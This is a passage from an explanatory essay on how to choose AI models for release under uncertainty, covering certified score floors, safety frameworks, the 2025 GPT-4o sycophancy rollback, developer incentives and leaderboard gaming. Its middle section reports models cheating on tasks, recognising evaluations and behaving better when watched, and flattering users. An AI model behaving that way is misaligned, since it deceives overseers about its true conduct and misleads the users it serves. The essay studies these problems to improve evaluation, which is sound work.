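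Shihab and colleagues repeated the process 500 times with new prompts and random seeds, and used another 30,000 prompts to approximate each candidate's true 10th percentile. The chosen candidate's floor was valid in 96.4% of trials, against a guarantee of 95%. The average certified floor was 62.4, 1.5 points higher than with Bonferroni on the same proposals. StepCOPS certified 10.8 candidates per trial and abstained in 2.4% of trials, while Bonferroni certified 7.4 and abstained in 5.6%.

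The differences from choosing by average score were much larger:

| Basis of choice | Average score | 10th percentile | Trials with no choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 82.4 | 49.6 | 0% |
| Highest observed 10th percentile | 79.1 | 60.7 | 0% |
| Highest average among candidates that pass a failure test | 80.0 | 62.4 | 4.8% |
| Highest floor certified with Bonferroni | 78.1 | 64.1 | 5.6% |
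| Highest floor certified with StepCOPS | 78.6 | 65.1 | 2.4% |

The candidate with the best average ranked 18th of 24 by its 10th percentile. StepCOPS gave up 3.8 points of average score and gained 15.5 points on the worst tenth of answers. Ranking the candidates by their observed 10th percentile was enough to gain 11.1 of those points, so most of the gain came from looking at bad answers at all. Certification adds a figure the chooser can rely on. The observed 10th percentile of the candidate chosen by that ranking was too high by 1.9 points on average, another example of the optimizer's curse.

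The third row is closest to the two-step rule. It gave up 2.4 points of average score for a gain of 12.8 on the worst tenth, which many developers would probably prefer to StepCOPS's own choice. Shihab and colleagues also recommend this kind of rule for practical use. If the bounds are valid for all candidates at once, the chooser can keep those above a fixed floor and take the best average among them without further correction. In a separate test on simulated robot control, choosing the highest floor lowered the average return by about 9%, and choosing the best average above a floor recovered most of that loss.

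StepCOPS abstains much more often when it has less data. It abstained in 18.4% of trials with 500 certification prompts instead of 2,500, and in 1.0% with 5,000. Proposing a higher floor, at the 9th percentile, raised the certified floor by only 0.6 points but raised the abstention rate to 12.6%.

The guarantee covers the worst tenth of answers as the three judges score them, but it doesn't protect against rare disasters. A candidate could have a 10th percentile score of 65 and still help one user in 1,000 to build a weapon. The certification data couldn't rule this out even for a single candidate, since at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 there is an 8% chance of seeing no failures in 2,500 trials.

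### Why candidates that pass still disappoint

The economist Herbert Simon called someone who accepts any option that is good enough a *satisficer*. Satisficers can still be disappointed by the optimizer's curse even though they don't pick the top score, because a candidate near the threshold is more likely to pass if the errors in its evaluation favor it. A 2013 working paper in economics, *The Satisficer's Curse*, is named after this kind of disappointment. It cites Edward Lazear's work on the Peter principle, the observation that people do worse after a promotion. Lazear's explanation is that workers who clear the bar for promotion were partly lucky, and the luck doesn't last.

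Suppose that candidates' true safety, on a scale of 0 to 100, averages 90 with a standard deviation of 2, that the test has a standard error of 2, and that the floor is 92. A candidate that scores exactly 92 has an expected true value of 91, halfway between its score and the average, because the test's error has the same spread as true safety. Candidates that score 92 or more average 93.7 on the test, but their true safety averages 91.8, and about 55% of them are below the floor.

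Requiring the 95% lower bound to exceed the floor of 92 helps a lot, but less than "95%" suggests. A candidate has to score at least 95.3 to pass. Those that pass have an average true value of 93.2, and about 21% of them are still below the floor. The 95% limits how often an unsafe candidate passes, not the share of passing candidates that are unsafe. Here 84% of all candidates are below the floor, so even a small fraction of them makes up a large part of the few that pass. A chooser who cares about how many passing candidates are unsafe needs to calculate the probability that a candidate is above the floor given its score, which requires a prior.

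Choosing the most useful candidate from those that passed can make the problem worse. If more useful candidates tend to be less safe, this step favours those that passed by luck. A chooser can correct for chance by retesting the selected candidate on fresh trials before release and keeping the incumbent if it fails.

### Adding safeguards until the system passes

A candidate that fails the minimum requirement doesn't have to be dropped. The chooser can add safeguards, such as human review or a monitoring system, and apply the requirement to the whole arrangement. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a reliability target. It finds the cheapest form of human oversight that meets the target on one set of cases, then tests that arrangement on new cases. If no form of oversight meets the target, the agent doesn't qualify.

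A test of this approach used 16 AI agents and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%, so a leaderboard would show them as nearly equal. But to reach the required reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its errors.

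Safeguards can also make a very strict floor easier to demonstrate. Showing directly that fewer than 1 in 100,000 dangerous requests get a harmful answer takes 300,000 clean trials. If a developer shows that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 and that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those failures, the combined rate is also below 1 in 100,000. That takes about 3,000 clean trials of the model and 300 of the monitor (with 95% confidence in each part, and so at least 90% in both). But the monitor has to be tested on harmful answers that the model actually produces. If the disguised requests that get harmful answers from the model also tend to get past the monitor, its miss rate on those could be far above 1 in 100, and the combined rate could then exceed 1 in 100,000.

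### What developers' frameworks require

Several developers have published policies for deciding when a powerful model is safe enough to release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares these policies and describes their conditions for halting development or deployment if a developer's safeguards are insufficient. The policies treat safety as a minimum requirement, since they make no exception for a very useful model with inadequate safeguards.

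In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards that its policy required for models that could substantially help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It hadn't established that the model had this capability, but it could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. This resembles the lower-bound rule applied to safety, because Anthropic acted on the worst level of danger it couldn't exclude.

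The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar structure. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, this requirement also covers development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two reports, one on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and one on how well the safeguards work. An internal group of leaders reviews both and advises on whether the model is safe enough. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

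At the end of that month, no candidate passed. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that for safety reasons, OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. When no candidate passes, the last branch of the two-step rule applies, and users keep the existing system.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a safety case covers one system, while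 a safety framework covers a whole company. It also argues that writing out the argument is a useful way to stress-test it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold release if the evidence falls short. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it can't yet count on the model to behave well. Before external release, it also re-examines the warnings its monitors raised during internal use. These reviews make safety a minimum requirement at each stage, with the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe.

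A safety case can draw on evidence that the 3/n calculation can't use, such as how a model is isolated from the internet. Developers need such evidence because nobody can run millions of realistic trials of a disaster. But the standard of "sufficiently minimized" has no numerical threshold, so it depends on judgement, and two reviewers could disagree about whether a model passes on the same evidence. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

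### Who decides whether a model has passed?

The academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, found it odd that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a good argument for a minimum safety requirement, but it doesn't help decide how strict the requirement should be, because all brakes fail at some rate. Baronchelli also noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm, so outsiders couldn't tell how strict a requirement OpenAI had applied.

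The main criticism was that the company applies the test to itself. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, called for independent oversight so that such choices don't depend only on a voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, who works on AI in health, wanted governments to set enforceable limits. A developer that sets its own floor, judges its own evidence and loses money if the model fails has a motive to pass it, although the decision on Astra shows that this doesn't always happen. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. This gives outsiders access to the evidence, but access alone doesn't let them stop a release.

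Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem, and asked for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. A minimum safety requirement needs this evidence for a statistical reason too, because once a developer has used a set of trials to improve a model, 30,000 results on them without a failure no longer show that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

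## What can pessimism do when the tests measure the wrong thing?

Thirty thousand clean trials are good evidence of safety only if they resemble what users will ask for. The same goes for A's 6,600 tasks. Suppose A could attempt an unlimited number of tasks of the same kind, and call its average result $t$. The difference between its score $x$ and its true value $v$ then has two parts:

$$x-v=(x-t)+(t-v)$$

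More tasks reduce the sampling error, $x-t$, but not the proxy gap, $t-v$, which a confidence interval doesn't cover.

A's standard error is 0.5 points, so its sampling error is probably within 1 point. If the proxy gap could be up to 5 points in either direction, the total error could reach 6 points. Quadrupling the test to about 26,000 tasks would halve the standard error but reduce that total only to 5.5 points.

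If the gaps differ between candidates, the tests could underrate the best candidate by 5 points and overrate the chosen one by 5, so the chooser could lose 10 points even with unlimited testing. Shihab and colleagues' regret bound therefore includes twice the largest gap. The optimizer's curse also applies to the gaps. If 24 candidates were equally good but their gaps varied independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's test average would be almost 6 points too high, however long the test.

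### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI engineers made many versions of the update. The company picked the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

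OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rest of the review. The offline evaluations, which run on prepared datasets, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Some of the experts who spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI had no launch test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. It had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back a version with good results, and it chose to launch.

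The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

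The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, the testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees told them the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's A/B tests also use those ratings, so they were likely to reward the same behaviour the training had encouraged.

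OpenAI later said launching had been "the wrong call". It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models before release.

### What each rule would have chosen

OpenAI didn't publish HH's scores, but most of the rules would probably have approved it. HH did best in the A/B test, so it would have won under the highest-score rule and the upper-bound rule. Shrinkage would have reduced its measured gain, but not below zero unless OpenAI expected updates to do harm on average. The lower-bound rule might have required a larger A/B test, but HH would have won with enough users.

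Maximin and minimax regret depend on a list of scenarios, and no test on OpenAI's list measured sycophancy. Gamma-maximin would have allowed for doubt about how much users liked HH, but not about whether their approval was a good sign. HH also passed the safety floor because the blocking tests covered other kinds of harm.

A chooser who assumed that every update might have a large hidden fault could have blocked HH, but would also have blocked all the good updates. Only a rule that gave weight to the testers' warning could have blocked HH and still let ordinary updates through.

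A rule that lets testers veto a launch doesn't have to be pessimistic. Suppose that out of 100 updates that test well, 95 are 2 points better than the incumbent and 5 have a hidden fault that makes them 20 points worse. Testers object to 70% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. On average, a veto would block 3.5 faulty updates, which avoids a loss of 70 points, and 19 sound ones, which gives up a gain of 38. The veto is worth having even though most of the updates it blocks are fine. If testers objected to half of the sound updates, it would give up 95 points, and OpenAI would do better to ignore their objections.

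We can't tell from the GPT-4o case which of these is more realistic, because neither account mentions how often testers had objected to updates that turned out well. A vague objection is also a good reason to run another test before deciding. A suitable kind of test already existed, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

If OpenAI had held back HH, users would have been left with GG, the late-March version OpenAI reverted to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG as sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it partly to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

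### Identical data, opposite outcomes

In some cases no rule can detect the problem from the data. Shihab and colleagues prove this with a record that contains only one action, which always earned 0. A new candidate would always take a different action, which earns -1 in one possible environment and +1 in another.

The record is identical in both environments, so any procedure that uses only the record must give the same guarantee in both. For that guarantee to be valid in the first environment, it can't exceed -1, which is already known to be the lowest possible reward. If the reward had no known minimum, the procedure could give no finite guarantee. Collecting more of the same data wouldn't help, because the new action would never appear in it.

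Users' ratings can have the same limitation. If people give equally high ratings to a more helpful model and a more flattering one, the chooser can't tell from the ratings alone which model they have.

The theorem is only about guarantees, so a chooser can still have good reasons to take the risk. Someone who thinks the +1 environment is more likely would choose the new candidate if they maximize expected value. Maximin would have them keep the old action. Minimax regret would leave them indifferent, because either choice could turn out 1 point worse than the other. Each of these answers depends on assumptions that the data can't test.

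When the recorded data contains relevant evidence, pessimistic scoring can make overestimates less common. Shihab and colleagues checked 140 candidate-task pairs in simulated robot control. A standard method of scoring candidates from recorded data overstated their actual 10th-percentile result in 23.6% of pairs, while a pessimistic method did so in 6.4%. But they could only measure this by running the candidates in the simulator, and anyone who can do that has less need of the pessimistic score.

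### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, so a model that is careful only during tests could produce the same results as one that is always careful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts from evaluations and from real conversations and coding sessions. Given one of each, the models would rank the evaluation as more test-like 76 to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness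 to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

We can't tell from these results how often models change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises earlier findings that suggest the effect is often small. Sheshadri and colleagues found that compliance differed by more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues found that models' behaviour changed little when they mentioned being tested.

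Some newer models may respond more strongly to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that gave two Anthropic models an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. Adding one sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model cheated less in both conditions, so the sentence didn't change how the two ranked. But a chooser who saw only the 7% would badly underestimate how much Fable 5.2 cheats without the sentence, and a longer test that included the sentence would make them more confident in the wrong figure.

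In its audits, Anthropic linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. The company gave little information about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

Pessimism assumes that the tests make candidates look too good, so the direction of the tests' error matters. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control robots, found some evidence for this assumption. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. However, the episodes may have differed in other ways, and test awareness had no systematic effect on outcomes.

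Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's agent safety evaluations and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. If a model scores too low because it misunderstood the test, lowering its score further, in case it recognized the test and behaved better, increases the error.

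An evaluator can also decide that the results aren't usable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. Declining avoids false reassurance, but the developer still has to decide whether to release the model.

### Setting an allowance by judgement

A chooser who suspects a gap between test scores and performance in use can widen each candidate's interval by subtracting an allowance from its lower bound. Subtracting the same allowance from every bound doesn't change their order, but it can determine whether a candidate replaces an incumbent whose performance in use is already known. If the incumbent scores 75 in use, an allowance of 5 points lowers A's bound from 78 to 73, and the chooser keeps the incumbent. An allowance of 2 lowers A's bound only to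 76, and the chooser switches to A.

Shihab and colleagues prove that a deduction like this is valid if the assumption behind it is true. Suppose at least 98% of answers score no more than 5 points above their real quality. Then the 10th percentile of real quality is at least the 8th percentile of the scores minus 5 points. But the theorem can't be used to check whether 98% and 5 points are the right figures. Economists' penalties for misspecified models have the same limitation, since someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

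A developer can set the allowance using the differences between earlier models' test scores and their later performance. OpenAI has started tracking the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured. But such records cover only models that the developer released, and the gap can change quickly between versions. In peralice's experiment, the one-sentence notice made a difference of 4 points for Fable 5.1 and 27 for Fable 5.2.

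An allowance can block real improvements. In the example, A scores 4 points higher than the incumbent, and the chooser gives up that gain if the 5-point gap doesn't exist.

### Using tests with different weaknesses

Averaging several tests reduces the gap if the tests are wrong in different ways. Suppose each test's gap has a standard deviation of 3 points. The average gap over four tests has a standard deviation of 1.5 points if the gaps are independent, but 2.4 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding more tests cannot reduce the standard deviation below 2.1.

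Shihab and colleagues tested whether their jury of three judge models was harder to mislead than a single judge. They made superficial changes to answers that should not have affected the ratings. The changes altered some individual judges' verdicts up to 19.6% of the time, but the jury's at most 8.9%. The judges came from different model families, so they were less likely to share a bias.

OpenAI also had several kinds of evidence about HH, but the training and the A/B test both relied on what users liked. A sycophancy test would have been more useful than a larger A/B test. But averaging can hide such a test's result. If the score on one test out of ten falls by 15 points and the others rise by 2 points each, the average still goes up. A chooser should therefore investigate large disagreements between tests.

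Adding tests costs money, and it also rejects more good candidates if any one test can block a release. With ten independent tests that each wrongly reject a good candidate 5% of the time, such a candidate has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

More realistic tests can narrow the gap itself. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes replaying recent user conversations with the new model replacing the old one. The prompts are more representative than invented ones, and the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI says this has already revealed blind spots in its usual evaluations and influenced deployment decisions. Outsiders generally can't repeat the test, because developers usually can't share private conversations. Replay also can't fully show how a new model would change what users say next, which matters for faults like sycophancy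 that can build up over a long conversation.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI built evaluations from the failures in its limited internal release and found that improving performance on them led to safer behaviour in use.

The first users are exposed to any failures, and the chooser still has to measure the right thing. HH's A/B test was a small release to real users, but the company looked mainly at whether they liked the model and came back.

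Rare harm is also hard to detect in a small release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 users has about an even chance of including nobody affected. OpenAI would need about 34,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an update that doubled the rate, using an ordinary 5% significance test. It would also have to look for the harm, and when HH launched it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

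### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

Cohen and Hutter (2020) take a mathematical approach to guarding against unforeseen failures in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. They design an idealised agent that avoids causing things that have never happened before, even if its designers can't describe what they are worried about.

The agent starts with a large collection of *world-models*, each of which predicts the consequences of any action, and updates their probabilities as it learns. Before acting, it selects the most probable world-models until their total probability reaches a fixed threshold $\beta$, say 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across the selected models. This rule resembles Gamma-maximin, except that models drop out of the set when the evidence makes them improbable enough.

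The agent can also let a *mentor*, such as a human, choose the action. It is more likely to do so if the mentor might achieve much more than the agent's own cautious plan, and it always does so if that plan's worst-case value is zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks the mentor to choose.

In the safety result, the problem of identical data helps the agent. For any event that has never happened, we can imagine a world-model that matches reality exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, this model predicts the data as well as the true model does, so the data can't rule it out. If $\beta$ is large enough to keep the model in the set, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent will choose another plan or defer to the mentor.

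If the agent initially gives this world-model a probability of $w$, the chance that it ever causes the event on its own is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w}$$

If $w$ is one in a million, keeping that chance below 1% requires $\beta$ to be 99.999999%. Watching the mentor first can help by eliminating other models, which raises the starting probability of this one.

The guarantee holds only if the agent's models include the true world and models in which disaster follows each event. The full calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. The performance results also hold only in the long run and give no limit on how long the agent will take to match its mentor.

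The agent can't tell a harmful new event from a beneficial one, so it avoids both. Cohen and Hutter write that "the purpose of pessimism is to discourage novelty", but they show that the agent can still improve on a mentor in a simple case. If the mentor chooses between two familiar actions by tossing a coin, the agent learns to take the better one more often, which doesn't require anything unprecedented.

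A release team could apply the idea by treating the incumbent as the mentor and keeping it whenever a fairly probable account of the new candidate ends in disaster. A simpler version would subtract a penalty from a candidate's score based on how much it differs from earlier systems. Every new model differs from earlier ones in some way, so the team would first have to decide which differences count. It would also need a safe incumbent. A team that followed precedent in April 2025 would have kept GG, which was already sycophantic.

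## What does each rule reward developers for doing?

A developer who knows the chooser's rule can prepare for it. Before the chooser sees a score, the developer has decided how many variants to try, how much testing to pay for, how far to depart from earlier designs and which tests to build for. To see how each rule affects these decisions, suppose the developer only wants its candidate to be chosen. It can't falsify a score, but it doesn't have to mention the variants it dropped.

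### Paying for more tests

C scored 80 on 100 tasks. Suppose its developer pays for more testing, until C has attempted 2,500 tasks, and the score stays at 80. The standard error falls from 4 points to $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/2500}=0.8$. With bounds two standard errors from the score, the rules now give these results:

| Rule | A | B | C after 100 tasks | C after 2,500 tasks | Winner before and after |
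|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 79 | 81 | 80 | 80 | B, then B |
| Upper bound | 80 | 85 | 88 | 81.6 | C, then B |
| Lower bound | 78 | 77 | 72 | 78.4 | A, then C |
| Bayesian, prior mean 76 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 | A, then C |
| Gamma-maximin, prior means 76 to 78 | 78.8 | 78.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 | A, then C |
| Maximin over suites | 78 | 72 | 68 | 68 | A, then A |

(The last row assumes that the suite results don't change either.)

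The same test leads to C being chosen under three rules and rejected under the upper-bound rule. Developers therefore have an incentive to stop testing early when the upper-bound rule is used. A candidate that scores 80 on 25 tasks has an upper bound of 96, so under this rule it beats a rival that scores 90 on 1,000 tasks.

The developer can't count on the score staying at 80. If candidates like C average 76, C's true score is probably about 77, and C has only an 8% chance of finishing the longer test with a lower bound above A's 78. If they average 78, the chance is 27%. Paying for the test makes most sense for a developer who has private reasons to think C is as good as it looks, so the lower-bound rule discourages developers who doubt their own candidate.

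### Gambling when behind

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) models developers who benefit only from having the top model on a leaderboard. A developer who is behind therefore has a reason to take risks.

Take a candidate with a true value of 78. Its rival has scored 81 with a standard error of 0.5. The chance that the weaker candidate wins depends on how many tasks it attempts:

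| Tasks attempted by the weaker candidate | 6,600 | 385 | 100 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-score rule | 0% | 8% | 23% | 36% |
| Upper-bound rule | 0% | 54% | 85% | 94% |
| Lower-bound rule | 0% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Under the highest-score rule, the weaker developer wants a short, noisy test, and the stronger one wants a long test. The lower-bound rule removes nearly all of the benefit of noise, because a noisier test requires a luckier score. To be chosen, the weaker candidate must score more than two standard errors above its true value, and the chance of that is less than 2.3%, however short the test is.

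Developers can also gamble on the design. Suppose the true value of a cautious design has a mean of 79 points and a standard deviation of 1, while that of a novel design has a mean of 77 and a standard deviation of 5. Against a rival worth 81, with perfectly accurate tests, the cautious design wins 2% of the time and the novel one 21%, so the developer should choose the novel design even though it is worse on average. If both designs were 4 points better, the cautious one would win 98% of the time and the novel one 50%, so a developer in the lead should choose the cautious design.

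This second kind of gamble can be good for the chooser. If ten developers each build the cautious design, the best of the ten will be worth about 80.5 on average, compared with about 84.7 if they all build the novel one. An accurate test lets the chooser keep the successes and discard the failures. Noise in the tests offers no such benefit, because a lucky score doesn't make a system perform any better after release.

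The lower-bound rule can discourage developers from submitting large changes. Suppose the chooser replaces the incumbent only if the lower bound on the measured gain is above zero, and both systems attempt the same 400 tasks. If the new version changes the result on a share $d$ of the tasks, the standard error of the gain is about $\sqrt{d/400}$. A reworded prompt that changes 5% of results therefore needs a measured gain of about 2.2 points to be accepted, while a new design that changes 30% needs about 5.5 points. A developer with a fixed testing budget will find it easier to get small changes accepted, and may never submit a new design that could have gained 4 points.

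### Choosing which tests count

Under maximin, B loses because of its 72 on the third suite. Its developer gains nothing by raising B's score on the first suite, and needs more than 6 extra points on the third to beat A. B would also win if its developer persuaded the chooser to drop the third suite, since the lowest results would then be 79 for A, 83 for B and 82 for C. More subtly, the developer could propose merging the first and third suites. The lowest results would then be 79, 80 and 79, so B would win without any change to the system or the tasks. A's developer has equally good reasons to insist on three separate suites, so the developers will spend some effort arguing about categories that they could have spent improving their systems.

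Minimax regret can instead reward a developer for entering an extra candidate. If every true value within two standard errors counts as possible, the rule selects A when C is included and B when C is left out. A's developer would therefore gain by entering a system like C, even if that system had no chance of being chosen.

When a ranking has many categories, weak entries can also be worth submitting because they might win a category. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* gives the example of a model that can't top the overall ranking but might come first among open-weight models.

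A flawed definition of a score can directly reward the wrong behaviour. Arena, which ranks AI models by how they do with its users, also scores AI agents on several kinds of behaviour, including steerability. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the steerability score used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model therefore earned no credit for getting everything right the first time, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to pass. Arena changed the definition in September 2026. Nothing suggests that a developer exploited the old one, but a developer who trained for that score would have had no reason to prevent mistakes.

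Developers can also train on the test. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the datasets in a benchmark as voters and the models as election candidates. It calculates the smallest share of datasets a developer would have to include in training to put a given model on top. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set that works. This difficulty is weak protection, since a developer only needs a set small enough to train on, and could train on every public dataset.

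Even honest developers will put resources into the capabilities that the common test rewards. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models how they divide resources among capabilities. It also describes work by Donahue and Raghavan, who found that ranking by the ordinary win rate can make models more alike, while a weighted win rate can encourage specialisation. So a leaderboard may lead developers to adopt the same popular style while encouraging those who are behind to gamble. Which effect is stronger for a developer probably depends on how far behind it is.

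### Track records

A Bayesian chooser may use a separate prior for each developer. Suppose an established developer's models average 78 and newcomers' models average 76, both with a standard deviation of 2. If the established developer and a newcomer each submit a candidate that scores 81 on 385 tasks, the expected values are 79.5 for the established developer's candidate and 78.5 for the newcomer's. To match 79.5, the newcomer's candidate would need to score 83 on 385 tasks or 81 on about 900.

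The newcomer's burden comes from the lower average. If newcomers vary more, with a standard deviation of 4, the chooser should put more weight on the score, and the newcomer's expected value rises to 80. A chooser who marks a newcomer down just for having no record adds a penalty that isn't in the Bayesian rule.

A developer with a good record can also benefit from testing less. Suppose a developer's models average 82, but its new model's true score is only 79. Taking that record into account, a chooser would on average estimate the new model's score at 81.4 after 100 tasks and 79.4 after 2,500, so the developer would rather stop at 100.

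Gamma-maximin rewards developers for evidence that makes the choice of prior matter less. C's longer test narrows the range of C's expected value from 1.6 points to less than 0.3 and raises the bottom of the range by 2.6 points. Evidence about other models also helps. If a developer can show that the average for such candidates is at least 77 rather than 76, the lowest expected value rises by 0.8 points for C (with 100 tasks), 0.5 for B and less than 0.1 for A. Developers of candidates with little testing therefore have the most to gain from disputing the pessimistic priors.

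### The incentives compared

| Rule | Variants | Testing | Design | Tests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Try many and publish the best | Short if behind, long if ahead | Risky if behind, safe if ahead | Train for whatever sets the score | Private variants and tuning for the test observed, the rest derived |
| Upper bound | Try many | As little as possible | New, with no record | Prefer small, noisy tests | Derived |
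| Lower bound | Try many if they can stay hidden | Long, unless variants can stay hidden | Small changes | Prefer large, precise tests | Derived |
| Maximin | Try many if they can stay hidden | Long on every suite, so that none looks weak by chance | Even performance | Repair the weakest suite, or get it dropped or merged | Derived |
| Minimax regret | Enter candidates that make rivals look worse | Depends on the rivals | Never far behind the best | Dispute suites with a large deficit | Derived |
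| Bayesian expected value | Retry one design and hide the failures | Long if better than the record, short if worse | Types with a good record | Collect evidence about similar models | Derived |
| Gamma-maximin | As for the Bayesian rule | Long | Types that few people doubt | Rule out the pessimistic priors | Derived |

"Derived" means that the incentive follows from the arithmetic. This doesn't show whether developers respond to the incentive, and most of the evidence on that comes from a single leaderboard that ranks by score.

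### The Leaderboard Illusion

On Chatbot Arena (since renamed Arena), users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using records of about 2 million contests. To find models that developers were testing in private, they collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models for their identity. They linked 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Including variants on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images, Meta's total was 43. They found none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because a model's output about who made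 it is sometimes wrong. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The developers could see how each variant did and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues simulated this with variants whose true scores varied around 1,200. The paper's main account of the simulation puts the best of 20 variants about 50 points above the average, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. In another simulation, a developer with a slightly weaker family of models overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted one.

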